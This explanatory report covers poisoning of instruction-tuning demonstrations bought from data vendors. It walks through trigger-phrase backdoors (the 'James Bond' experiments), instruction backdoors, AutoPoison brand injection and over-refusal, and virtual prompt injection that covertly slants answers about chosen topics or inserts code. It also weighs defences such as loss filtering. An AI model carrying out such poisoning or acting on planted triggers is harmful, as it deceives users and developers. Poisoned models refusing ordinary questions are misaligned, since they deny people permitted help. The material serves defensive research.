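# Poisoning instruction-tuning and expert demonstration data bought from contractors

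## Demonstration data, its outside suppliers and what poisoning means

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples so that a machine-learning model learns a behaviour its developer does not want. Developers of chatbots and coding assistants train their models in stages, and an attacker can target any stage. In the first, pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The pretrained model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further on demonstrations. A demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer for the model to imitate, such as a tax question with an accountant's reply or a bug report with the corrected code.

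This further training is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It is also called instruction tuning when the demonstrations span many kinds of request, so that the model learns to follow instructions in general. Expert answers take time to write, and developers buy many of them from data vendors, firms that hire people to produce training data and then sell it. A contributor is a person who writes or checks data for such a vendor. The developer trains its model to copy what contributors wrote, so anyone who controls a small part of that writing has some influence over the model, and researchers can test how much.

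### One demonstration, from order to training set

Suppose a developer finds that its model is weak at planning biology experiments and orders demonstrations to fix this. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes buying data from the customer's side. The buyer signs a contract, agrees on instructions with the vendor, and then receives weekly batches, the first of which are only partly usable. This account is only a rough guide, because Lambert was buying preference data and notes that buying written demonstrations differs.

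The vendor finds contributors. Applicants for one job, Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, send a résumé, talk for three minutes with an AI interviewer and complete a paid assessment. Those who pass receive tasks. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a real task, which was to compare the laboratory methods for studying variants in the stretches of human DNA that regulate genes, then recommend one for a budget under $50,000. At least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering such questions, spending about two hours on each. OpenAI used the answers to help its models handle similar requests from customers.

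Several people may work on one demonstration. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers, reports that some contributors write prompts and others write the ideal answer, which the trade calls a "golden output". Some also write a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps between the question and the final answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. The work then goes to reviewers. Managers refer to the buyer only as "the client". After review, the vendor delivers the batch to the developer, who can combine it with demonstrations from other sources and train on the combined data.

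Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* describes a public dataset of 10,000 demonstrations by skilled human annotators, including 4,560 requests to generate text and 350 coding tasks. The card's fields for the annotation process and the annotators' identity are blank.

Poisoned examples are demonstrations that someone made or altered to give the model a behaviour its developer does not want. Fifty of them would be a small share of a set of that size, and one person could plausibly produce them. At two hours an answer, they would take 100 hours, or five to ten weeks at the 10 to 20 hours a week in Mercor's listing.

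### What training does with an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, determine those probabilities, and training adjusts the weights to shrink a quantity called the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for one demonstration with prompt $x$ and answer tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is

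$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives each token of the demonstrated answer, summed over all the tokens. Lambert explains that the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that the developer masks the prompt, so the model reads the prompt's tokens but learns only from the answer's. Some researchers compute the loss on both the prompt and the answer. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies contributors who poison a dataset to extract private data from the finished model, does this in its main experiments.

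The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the demonstrated answer, not on whether that answer is true or good. Suppose the demonstration labels a film review with the one-token answer "Positive". If the model already gives that token a probability of 0.95, the loss is about 0.05. If it gives the token 0.02, the loss is about 3.9. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that makes the demonstrated token more likely. The push on the token's raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability) equals one minus its current probability, so it is 0.05 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. An unlikely answer therefore changes the model much more than a likely one, whether it reflects expert knowledge or sabotage.

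Developers rely on this indifference. A sample record on the Hugging Face card opens with a description of a timid chatbot called Bunny that stutters, and in the demonstrated answers Bunny stutters while giving the date of the burning of the Library of Alexandria. The developer wants the model to stutter only when the prompt calls for it, and demonstrations are a good way to teach such a conditional habit. The same training process can also teach a model a planted behaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

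Sound demonstrations outweigh bad ones only where the two conflict, even though the training loss is an average over the whole set. Suppose a set contains 9,950 sound demonstrations and 50 bad ones, and only the bad ones concern James Bond. The weights can then shift to fit the 50 while barely worsening the fit to the rest. If the 50 answers label hostile reviews as favourable, the ordinary reviews in the set discourage the model from learning that every hostile review is favourable, but it can still learn that hostile reviews about James Bond are, because that rule fits all the data. Or the model may simply memorise the 50 prompts and treat a new one about James Bond normally. Researchers run experiments to find out which happens, because it can't be worked out from the loss formula.

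Repetition also helps the attacker. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained their smaller models in batches of 128 examples and went through the data three times. With those settings, a set of 10,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned, takes about 78 steps per pass. The average batch contains only 0.64 poisoned examples, but the model trains on each poisoned example three times.

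Vendors also sell preference labels and scoring rubrics, and bad data in either would affect a model differently from bad demonstrations. To produce a preference label, a contributor reads two answers to one prompt and marks the better one. The contributor need not write either answer. Developers commonly use the labels to train a second model that scores answers, with the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$. Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. A rubric is a checklist that defines a good answer, and a developer can use it to grade the model's own attempts. This report covers demonstrations, in which the contributor supplies the words that the model learns to reproduce.

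### Triggers, labels and rates

Poisoning research took much of its vocabulary from work on image classifiers, and the terms don't fit language models perfectly. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers and found the same words used in different senses. For example, "stealthiness" has meant both that poisoned examples are hard to detect and that the attacker uses few of them.

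A trigger is the feature of a prompt that sets off the planted behaviour. It can be a fixed string, such as the meaningless "cf" used in some early experiments, or a topic or writing style. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. The choice of trigger affects who will set it off. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) used James Bond as an arbitrary example of a trigger. Any film fan might mention that name, while hardly anyone would end a question with "cf" by accident.

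Suppose each of the 50 poisoned examples pairs a film review that mentions James Bond with the answer "Positive". If the reviews are favourable, the answers are correct and a reviewer at the vendor finds nothing to fix. Such examples are called clean-label. They are dirty-label if the reviews are hostile, because the answers are then wrong, and a careful reviewer could catch them. Training on dirty-label examples changes the model more, since the model gives "Positive" a low probability after a hostile review and the loss is therefore larger. An attacker who uses clean-label examples to avoid detection gets a weaker effect from each one.

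The distinction between correct and incorrect labels is less clear for longer answers. An accurate but one-sided essay about a politician can't be marked correct or incorrect the way a sentiment label can. Fendley and colleagues propose measuring how far human labels diverge from the attacker's across the altered examples, whereas most papers treat label correctness as a yes-or-no property.

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, here 50, and the poisoning rate is their share of the training set, here 0.5%. If the developer buys ten times as much clean data and the attacker still supplies 50 examples, the rate falls to 0.05% but the count stays the same. A developer who hopes that more data will make the model safer therefore needs to know whether the attack's success depends on the count or the rate. A low overall rate can also be misleading, because the poisoned examples may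 be concentrated in one type of task. If the 50 replaced coding tasks in a dataset with the same mix of tasks as No Robots, they would be 0.5% of the whole dataset but 14% of its coding examples.

The attack success rate is the share of targeted test prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If a researcher writes 200 new hostile reviews that mention James Bond and the fine-tuned model calls 120 of them favourable, the attack success rate is 60%. A model trained only on clean data might misjudge 10 of the same reviews, so the baseline is 5%. Researchers also test the model on ordinary prompts, because a general drop in quality would alert the developer.

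When a model produces free text, researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Yan and colleagues checked whether the code their models wrote contained a harmless print statement, which a text search can confirm. They used ChatGPT to judge whether answers were negative about their topic. That is a less exact measurement, so a 40% success rate on this test is not equivalent to 40% on the code test.

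### The attacker that most studies assume

Most of the experiments assume an attacker who can only add examples to the fine-tuning data or alter some of the existing ones. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on instruction-tuned models, specifies that the attacker cannot change the pretrained model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the data, and cannot access the system prompts, which are the standing instructions a developer gives the deployed model. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which is about auditing models for this sort of poisoning, adopts the same limits.

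The attacker's knowledge varies within those limits. In Wan and colleagues' study, the attacker could place 50 to 500 examples in a much larger pool but had no access to the victim's weights, so they used a substitute model to choose the examples. The contributor in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* knows the purpose or domain of the fine-tuning but not which base model the developer uses, and may also practise on a substitute.

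In their review, Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. A supplier of demonstrations has no access to the training procedure, so results from model poisoning carry over poorly. They also fault many data-poisoning papers for assuming that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test the attack on it. A supplier who knows the buyer only as "the client" would have to guess that procedure.

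An attacker may, for example, want the model to slant its answers on a political topic or insert a line into the code it generates. Yan and colleagues tried both. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) is motivated by "secret loyalties", meaning models that covertly advance a particular actor's interests. The attacker also wants the model to behave normally on everything else, since abnormal behaviour would lead the developer to look for the cause.

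### Who could hold that position at a supplier

Yan and colleagues name a provider of annotation services as one possible attacker. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the vulnerability to developers' dependence on crowdsourced and open-source instruction data that is hard to vet. Someone in any of four positions within a vendor's operation could be the attacker.

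- A contributor can craft a whole example, prompt and answer, though only within the tasks on offer and before the reviewers see it.
- Vendor staff, such as project managers, may be able to edit or swap other people's work after the last check. They may also write the instructions that contributors follow.
- An intruder in the vendor's systems has similar reach if the stolen access includes permission to change files. With permission only to read them, the intruder can steal demonstrations but not poison them.
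- An AI tool that contributors use for drafting could carry the same slant into many people's work. Whoever controls the tool is then the attacker, and the contributors pass the text on in good faith. Data companies forbid such tools, but one contributor told Dzieza of switching off the monitoring software and asking chatbots for help.

The number of examples an attacker can poison depends on their position. A single contributor could supply 50 demonstrations out of 10,000 but is unlikely to supply 5,000, while a manager or an intruder might be able to alter any of them. Dirty-label examples are also much riskier for a contributor whose work is reviewed than for somebody who edits the batch after approval, because a reviewer may notice them.

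### Kinds of evidence

The most common evidence on what such an attacker could achieve comes from planted-behaviour experiments, in which researchers mix poisoned examples into a dataset, fine-tune a model on it and measure the attack success rate. These experiments show that an effect is possible under the test conditions. Other experiments vary the amount of poisoned or clean data and hold the rest fixed, which can show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset matters more. A mathematical model can connect these measurements and predict results for untested dataset sizes, as far as its assumptions hold.

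Developers rarely stop after one round of fine-tuning, so researchers also train poisoned models further and check whether the behaviour survives. Other evidence comes from observing the market, including who writes the demonstrations, who checks them and what has gone wrong at vendors. It helps in judging whether a real attacker could get the access that the experiments assume.

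## Experiments that tie a behaviour to a trigger phrase

The James Bond reviews come from an experiment that Wan and colleagues published in 2023. Earlier researchers had usually poisoned a single task, such as judging film reviews, and tested the model on the same task. Wan and colleagues wanted to know whether poisoning a few tasks would also affect tasks the attacker never touched. Their models were all versions of T5, which Google researchers described in 2020 and which is far weaker than any current assistant. Other researchers still copy the experiment's design, and some have repeated it on newer models.

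### Choosing the poisoned examples

An attacker can make poisoned examples without writing any new text. Wan and colleagues took existing datasets, used software to find people's names, and replaced those names with "James Bond". They then scored each resulting text for its likely effect on the model and kept the highest-scoring ones. For a clean-label attack, they searched only texts whose correct answer was already "Positive". For a dirty-label attack, they took strongly negative texts and changed the answer.

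They derived the scoring rule from a model much simpler than T5, a classifier that only counts words and short phrases:

$$p(\text{positive} \mid x) = \sigma(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_{|V|} x_{|V|})$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times phrase $i$ occurs in the text, $w_i$ is the weight the classifier gives that phrase, $|V|$ is the number of phrases it knows, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Call the trigger's count $x_T$ and its weight $w_T$. If the training label is "Positive", the loss is $-\log p(\text{positive} \mid x)$, and its gradient on the trigger's weight is

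$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -\frac{x_T}{1 + e^{w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_{|V|} x_{|V|}}} = -x_T \,\bigl(1 - p(\text{positive} \mid x)\bigr)$$

Training moves a weight against its gradient, so this example raises $w_T$. The increase is largest when the trigger occurs often and the classifier predicts the opposite label. The same factor, $1 - p$, makes a language model change more when trained on an unlikely answer than on a likely one.

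A language model has no single weight for "James Bond", so Wan and colleagues kept the two criteria and dropped the classifier. Their score is

$$\phi(x) = \text{Norm}(\text{count}(x)) - \text{Norm}(p(\text{positive} \mid x))$$

where count is the number of times the trigger appears, the probability comes from a substitute language model that the attacker trains, and Norm rescales each quantity so that its lowest value in the collection is 0 and its highest is 1. The table applies the formula to four reviews that the paper uses as an illustration.

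| Review, in brief | Count | p(positive) | Norm(count) | Norm(p) | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland characters, but James Bond rescues the film | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| James Bond strangely paired with himself, twice over | 3 | 0.22 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A classic story of love and loyalty | 1 | 0.92 | 0 | 1 | −1.00 |
| A new film with all the usual James Bond elements | 2 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

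An attacker with room for two examples would take the second and fourth. Warm praise comes last because the model already expects "Positive" there.

The top-scoring review is hardly favourable, which is typical of what the rule finds. A text that is labelled "Positive" but looks negative to a model is often mislabelled. Wan and colleagues had to remove many such texts by hand, and the clean-label examples that remained were often only faintly positive. The rule also gives higher scores to texts that repeat the name, and these can read oddly. One of their dirty-label examples lists James Bond three times in a row. A reviewer at a data vendor might well question a sentence like that, even if the answer beside it were correct.

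### What the model did on tasks it had not seen

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, five about sentiment and five about toxic or offensive language. They spread 20 to 400 poisoned examples evenly over three of the sentiment datasets and two of the toxicity datasets, and trained for ten passes through the data. They then tested the models on thirteen classification tasks absent from training, including product reviews, threats and hate speech. For each task, they took texts whose correct answer was the unfavourable one, inserted "James Bond", and counted how often the model gave the favourable answer instead.

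With dirty labels, the models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly all of these texts at the higher poison counts. 100 poisoned examples were enough to make the 3-billion-parameter model misclassify 92.8% of them. Accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't change.

The errors also spread well beyond reviews. A poisoned model could label a violent threat that mentioned James Bond as containing no threat, although nobody had poisoned a threat-detection task. It had apparently learned to associate the name with the favourable answer to any question. Other phrases worked at comparable rates, including "this talentless actor", which 100 examples turned into a sign of approval. When the attack made James Bond a sign of disapproval instead, the trigger worked 81% of the time.

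The 100 poisoned examples made up about 2% of a small training set of roughly 5,000, and the model trained on each example ten times. After two epochs, the same 100 examples produced a misclassification rate of 21.4%, and ordinary accuracy was 4.5% lower than after ten. Wan and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples but not the amount of clean data, so their results can't show whether 100 would still be enough in a set twenty times larger.

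The scoring rule mattered less than its derivation suggests. With 100 dirty-label examples, texts chosen by the rule gave misclassification rates of 69.2% on the unseen sentiment tasks and 70.7% on the toxicity tasks, compared with 83.8% and 37.7% for texts chosen at random. (Both methods did worse here than the 92.8% in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain why.) Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, criticise the method on this ground but note that it spreads better to toxicity tasks. The result means that a crude attack can work for a contributor hired through a vendor. Somebody who can't train a substitute model could write hostile reviews and mark them favourable, if the people checking the data let them through.

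### The price of correct labels

Clean-label poisoning was much weaker. The misclassification rate was 55.6% with 100 examples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400, so 400 correctly labelled examples had less effect than 100 mislabelled ones. The 770-million-parameter model reached only 24.8%.

Other experiments also suggest that clean-label attacks need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones. Raghuram and colleagues worked mainly with a very small model of 80 million parameters and added a fixed phrase to reviews. Their clean-label attacks usually altered 5% of the favourable reviews in the training set. With dirty labels, 20 examples, or 0.2% of the unfavourable reviews, were enough for 100% success on four review datasets. Fendley and colleagues cite another study in which 90% success required poisoning 0.145% of the data with dirty labels and 1.5% with clean ones. The ratio differs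 between experiments, but an attacker who wants every answer to pass a check would probably need about ten times as many examples, perhaps more.

### The same test on newer models

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, repeated the dirty-label experiment on three more recent models with 2 to 3 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. They kept the ten tasks of about 500 examples each and the ten epochs, and used 150 poisoned examples, or 3% of the set. The attack success rate for "James Bond" was about 89% on Llama and Qwen and 99% on Gemma. An unpoisoned control phrase produced the same error about 20% of the time. The effect is large even against that high baseline, and it doesn't depend on a quirk of T5.

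They also planted three triggers in one model, and each worked about as well as it did alone. But this took 450 poisoned examples, 9% of the training set, which is a lot for one contributor to supply.

Their tests with altered triggers partly show what the model had learned. On Llama, in a run where the full name "James Bond" succeeded 87% of the time, "James" alone succeeded 43% of the time and "James Super Bond" 74%. Putting two words between the names lowered the rate to 50%. The model therefore responded to more than the exact string, but it had not formed a clean concept of the film character. Such a backdoor would also cause errors about other people called James, which a developer might notice.

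### Breaking the answers to any task

Training a model to treat a name as a good or bad sign only helps an attacker when the task calls for a judgement. Wan and colleagues therefore tried to make the model fail at any task involving a text that mentioned James Bond, including summarising and question answering. They trained it on a much broader set of 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others from categories absent from training. In the poisoned examples, the answer was either a random word or just the trigger phrase.

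Repeating the trigger worked better. Scores on the unseen tasks, which measure either exact matches or overlap with a reference answer, fell by an average of 39.3 points when James Bond appeared in the input, compared with 20.0 points for random words. A clean model also lost 8.1 points, partly because swapping names in a text can make the reference answer wrong.

The poisoned model's training examples repeated the trigger, but the model usually didn't. Instead, it wrote a single character or stopped at once, and its answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for the clean model. Wan and colleagues call this surprising. The attack ruined the answers without letting the attacker choose what replaced them, and users would soon complain about an assistant that answered every question about a public figure with a single letter.

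The damage depended heavily on the number of poisoned tasks. The researchers divided 756 poisoned examples among different numbers of tasks. With two tasks, the drop was 10.6 points, barely more than the clean model's. With 18 tasks it ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points depending on the run, and with 36 it stayed between 42.9 and 46.0. Once the poison covered enough tasks, five examples per task did nearly as much damage as twenty.

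An attacker who contributes to a single project is at a disadvantage, since hundreds of bad answers to one kind of request may have little effect on how the model handles other kinds.

### Filtering by loss

Dirty-label examples tend to have a high loss, so a developer could use loss to look for them. Wan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model for two epochs on data with 100 dirty-label examples, computed the loss on every training example, and discarded those with the highest loss. Removing half the poison meant discarding 6.3% of the training set, or about 315 examples, of which about 265 were not poisoned. A new model trained on the remaining data had a misclassification rate of 35.2%, down from 92.8%, and its ordinary accuracy was 3.0% lower.

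The result depends on when the developer measures the loss. If they measure it before any fine-tuning, removing half the poison means discarding 22.4% of the data. After six epochs it means discarding 53.2%, which is no better than discarding examples at random, because by then the model has learned the poisoned answers and no longer gives them a low probability. A developer who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned has no obvious way to pick the right moment.

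*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) later tested the filter on poisoned examples that teach a model to refuse certain requests. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, again no better than chance. The paper attributes this to the model's safety training, which had already taught it to refuse, so refusals were easy for it. But the measurement came after six epochs, when the filter had already stopped working in the original experiment, so this did not test the filter at its best.

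*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) gives a harder test, because it measures the loss after two epochs, as Wan and colleagues did. The poisoned examples come in training data offered as a way to raise a model's benchmark scores. If loss carried no information, a random poisoned example would have a higher loss than a random clean one half the time. In this experiment it did so about 3% of the time on one task and practically never on two others, because the model had learned the poisoned answers faster than the clean ones. A developer who discarded the examples with the lowest losses would have caught most of the poison, but would have had to know in advance to discard the lowest losses rather than the highest.

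Clean-label attacks have a different weakness. They need many poisoned examples, so the trigger becomes concentrated under one label. Raghuram and colleagues compared how often each word occurred in favourable and unfavourable reviews. With 5% of the favourable reviews poisoned, their trigger word "seriously" had the most lopsided count. To confirm that it was the trigger, they inserted the top-ranked words into unfavourable reviews and checked which one changed the model's answer. The method needs answers that fall into a few classes, so it would be hard to apply to essays.

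### Changing only the instruction

In the attacks described so far, the trigger is in the text that the model has to judge. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2024) changed only the instruction that precedes the text, leaving the text and its label intact. Suppose most reviews in a training set follow the instruction "Is this review positive or negative?" The attacker picks a few favourable reviews and gives them a different instruction, such as "Tell me honestly how this reads." Every answer is still correct, but the new instruction appears only with the answer "Positive", so the model can learn to give that answer to the instruction regardless of the review. At test time, the attacker puts the same instruction in front of a hostile review to get it classified as positive.

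Xu and colleagues showed ChatGPT texts paired with wrong labels and asked it for an instruction that would lead a model to give those labels. They also rewrote instructions in unusual syntax or a biblical style, and compared the results with those from older triggers such as inserted words and phrases.

The researchers poisoned about 1% of each training set, or between 32 and 77 examples, and the poisoned instructions totalled only about 1,000 tokens. The attack success rate averaged above 90% across four classification datasets. The best version of the attack averaged 95.4%, but reached only 88.5% on a dataset of emotions in tweets.

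A model poisoned on one dataset showed the backdoor behaviour, without further training, on 15 others that contained generative tasks instead. An attacker could also reuse a poisoned instruction made for one dataset on many others. The backdoor resisted continued fine-tuning, though training on human preferences and adding clean examples to the prompt weakened it somewhat.

These rates are much higher than Wan and colleagues got from clean labels, and the type of trigger probably explains much of the difference. An instruction can be identical in every poisoned example, whereas a film character's name appears in different places in different sentences. Raghuram and colleagues tested the effect of position by adding the phrase "tell me seriously" to film reviews. When the phrase was at the end of each poisoned review, their clean-label attack succeeded 99% of the time on similar reviews and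 85% on restaurant reviews from another dataset. When it was at random positions in training and testing, the rates were 64% and 13%.

The attack works only if somebody types the instruction, and few users will do so by chance unless it is a very ordinary phrase. It therefore suits an attacker who can also submit prompts to the finished model, for example to get an abusive post past an automated moderator. Raghuram and colleagues add that the request to ChatGPT does not ensure that the resulting instruction looks innocent, so a human inspector or another language model might detect it.

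They also point out that a contributor's job limits which attacks they can mount. Someone who only writes instructions for examples that the company supplies can't alter the answers, so they can mount only a clean-label attack. Someone who only answers fixed prompts can't add a trigger and can poison the data only by giving wrong answers. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that vendors who split these jobs need to check the prompt writers too.

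### How far a label is from a written answer

These experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning can attach a behaviour to a phrase and carry it into tasks that nobody poisoned. They are much weaker evidence about the long expert answers that developers now buy. In most of the tests the correct response is one word from a short list, so an attack counts as a complete success if the model gets that word wrong. Sivapiromrat and colleagues took the model's prediction by comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels, so the model could not respond with anything else.

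A slanted essay is harder to produce. The model has to choose hundreds of tokens that are fluent, relevant and slanted the same way, yet an honest author might also have written most of the tokens in a poisoned demonstration. When Wan and colleagues poisoned tasks with free-text answers, the model's output broke down and did not follow what the attacker intended.

The models tested also differ greatly from current ones. Wan, Raghuram, Sivapiromrat and their colleagues used models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and Wan and colleagues studied only instruction tuning, without the preference training that developers often add afterwards. In their experiments, the effect of model size depended on the attacker's aim. Larger models were easier to poison in the sentiment and toxicity tests, but when the aim was to break any task, the 11-billion-parameter model lost 25.0 points, compared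 with 36.9 for the smallest.

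## Experiments with virtual prompts and machine-written poisoned answers

Poisoned examples take much longer to write when the answer is a paragraph or a program than when it is a one-word label. Wan and colleagues avoided this work by swapping names in existing texts, but their attack on free-text tasks only broke the model's output. In 2023 two research groups had a language model write the poisoned answers instead, and many later studies have done the same.

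The attacker adds an instruction, such as "mention McDonald's", to an ordinary question and sends both to a capable model, known as the teacher. The teacher writes an answer that follows the instruction. The attacker then deletes the instruction and keeps the question and the slanted answer as a demonstration. A model trained on enough of these pairs learns to answer as if the instruction were still attached.

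### AutoPoison: one instruction for every prompt

Shu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, automated these steps with a method they called AutoPoison. They started with 52,000 demonstrations whose answers GPT-4 had written, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, as the teacher. In the content injection attack, the extra instruction was to include the word "McDonald's" in the answer. In the over-refusal attack, it was to explain why the teacher could not answer. The researchers replaced the answers in 1% to 10% of the examples (520 to 5,200) and trained Meta's OPT models, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, for three epochs.

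AutoPoison has no trigger. The extra instruction applies to every prompt, so the attacker hopes the brand will appear in answers of every kind. Shu and colleagues tested for this on about 15,000 human-written examples from another dataset. One poisoned model, asked for Sweden's most famous companies, listed McDonald's ahead of Ikea. Models mentioned the brand more often as the poisoning rate rose, and the larger OPT models were more susceptible. But Llama 2, the newest of three models with about 7 billion parameters, was more resistant than the other two at rates up to 5%. The middle-sized OPT model learned over-refusal fastest. The refusals included plausible reasons. For example, a poisoned model asked how airplanes fly replied that a detailed answer would require a thorough understanding of aerodynamics.

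The researchers compared this with cruder poison that needs no teacher. They inserted "at McDonald's" at a random point in existing answers, or replaced the answers with a single stock refusal. The inserted phrase had less effect on the model, and both kinds of crude poison were easier to spot. One way to measure this is perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

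Text that a model can easily predict has a low perplexity. Measured with a separate model, the original answers had an average perplexity of 3.90, compared with 7.38 for the answers with the inserted phrase and 4.86 for the teacher's McDonald's answers. The stock refusal scored 8.32, while the teacher's refusals scored 3.68, lower than the original answers. A developer who discarded the least predictable answers would therefore lose original answers before most of the teacher's refusals.

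Shu and colleagues explain that a language model tends to assign high probability to text written by another model, so training can make the poisoned answers more probable without changing the model much. Most tokens in a teacher model's answer probably have very little effect on the model being trained, so most of the effect comes from the few surprising ones, such as the brand name.

### Virtual prompt injection: an instruction for one topic

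Users would soon notice an assistant that brought up McDonald's in every conversation. Yan and colleagues wanted the hidden instruction to take effect only on a chosen topic, and called their attack virtual prompt injection. They define the behaviour of a successfully poisoned model $M$ as

$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{X}_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

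Here $x$ is the user's prompt and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The virtual prompt $p$ is an instruction that the user didn't type. The trigger scenario $\mathcal{X}_t$ is the set of all prompts that fit a description, such as "discussing Joe Biden". If a user asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan, the model responds as though the user had also asked for a negative portrayal of Biden.

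The trigger here is a topic rather than a string of characters, so people set it off simply by asking about that topic. Fendley and colleagues use the term "identity trigger" for attacks in which the attacker leaves the prompt unaltered. A reviewer who searches the prompts for odd phrases will therefore find none.

Yan and colleagues made the poisoned data in three steps:

1. ChatGPT wrote varied, open-ended prompts about the topic.
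2. The teacher, an OpenAI model called text-davinci-003, answered each prompt with the virtual prompt attached. This asked for a subtly more negative (or positive) attitude to the topic where appropriate.
3. The researchers removed the virtual prompt and paired each original prompt with the teacher's answer.

They replaced clean demonstrations in Alpaca, a public set of 52,000, with an equal number of these pairs, then fine-tuned Llama models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on it. Text-davinci-003 had also written Alpaca's clean answers, so the poisoned answers didn't stand out in style. To test the models, the researchers generated 200 new prompts per topic, and ChatGPT rated the attitude in each answer from −5 to +5, with any score below zero counted as negative.

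The clean 7-billion-parameter model gave no negative answers about Biden. With 26 poisoned examples, 0.05% of the training set, 26% of its answers were negative. This rose to 40% with 52 examples and 44.5% with 520, and adding more made no difference. Yan and colleagues suggest that the effect levels off because some prompts, such as a question about which president Biden served under, can't be given a slanted answer.

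The table gives the percentage of negative answers on three topics. Both poisoned models had 520 poisoned examples.

| Model | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Clean model, with the instruction typed into each prompt | 11.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| Model poisoned with AutoPoison | 10.5 | 34.5 | 22.0 |
| Model poisoned with a virtual prompt | 44.5 | 72.0 | 32.0 |
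| Teacher, with the instruction typed into each prompt | 44.0 | 76.5 | 34.0 |

AutoPoison did much worse on Biden, although it used the same instruction and the same number of examples. It poisoned the answers to random Alpaca prompts, and only seven of Alpaca's 52,000 prompts mention Biden, so hardly any of the 520 poisoned answers could have shown the slant. A contributor who only answers assigned prompts has the same problem, unless the project covers the targeted subject.

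Yan and colleagues think pretraining made OpenAI the easiest topic to slant and abortion the hardest. People had written about abortion for decades, while OpenAI was fairly new, so the model's attitude to it was easier to override. But the differences between topics may instead have come from the teacher's answers, since the last two rows of the table show the poisoned model within five points of the teacher on every topic. If the teacher slanted its training answers about as often as its test answers, fewer than half of the 520 poisoned examples about Biden were visibly negative.

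The slant mostly stayed on the targeted topic. The share of negative answers rose from 0% to 1.5% for Kamala Harris and from 35.5% to 36.0% for Donald Trump. The largest spillover was from OpenAI to its competitor DeepMind, whose share of negative answers rose from 6.2% to 11.5%. On 218 general requests, GPT-4 rated the poisoned model's answers 5.0 out of 10 for quality and the clean model's 5.1, so a developer checking general performance would not have noticed a problem.

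Positive slants changed less because the clean model was already favourable to two of the topics. The share of positive answers rose from 82.5% to 93.0% for Biden and from 82.0% to 97.0% for OpenAI. The clean model was less favourable to abortion, so the share of positive answers could rise further, from 35.5% to 73.0%.

Larger models were no more resistant to the poisoning. The researchers trained models with up to 65 billion parameters. To save computing resources, they used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. With 520 poisoned examples, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 33.0% in the smallest model to 40.5% in the largest, and the share about abortion rose from 16.0% to 28.0%.

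### A harmless line of code

Yan and colleagues also tried a virtual prompt that told the teacher to include a statement printing "pwned!" in any Python code it wrote. They tested the poisoned model on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 Python problems. With 520 poisoned examples, the statement appeared in 39.6% of the answers. It never appeared in answers from the clean model or from one poisoned with AutoPoison. It also appeared in 3.0% of the poisoned model's answers to Java problems. The poisoned model solved 12.8% of the Python problems and the clean one 9.8%, so the attack hadn't damaged its coding.

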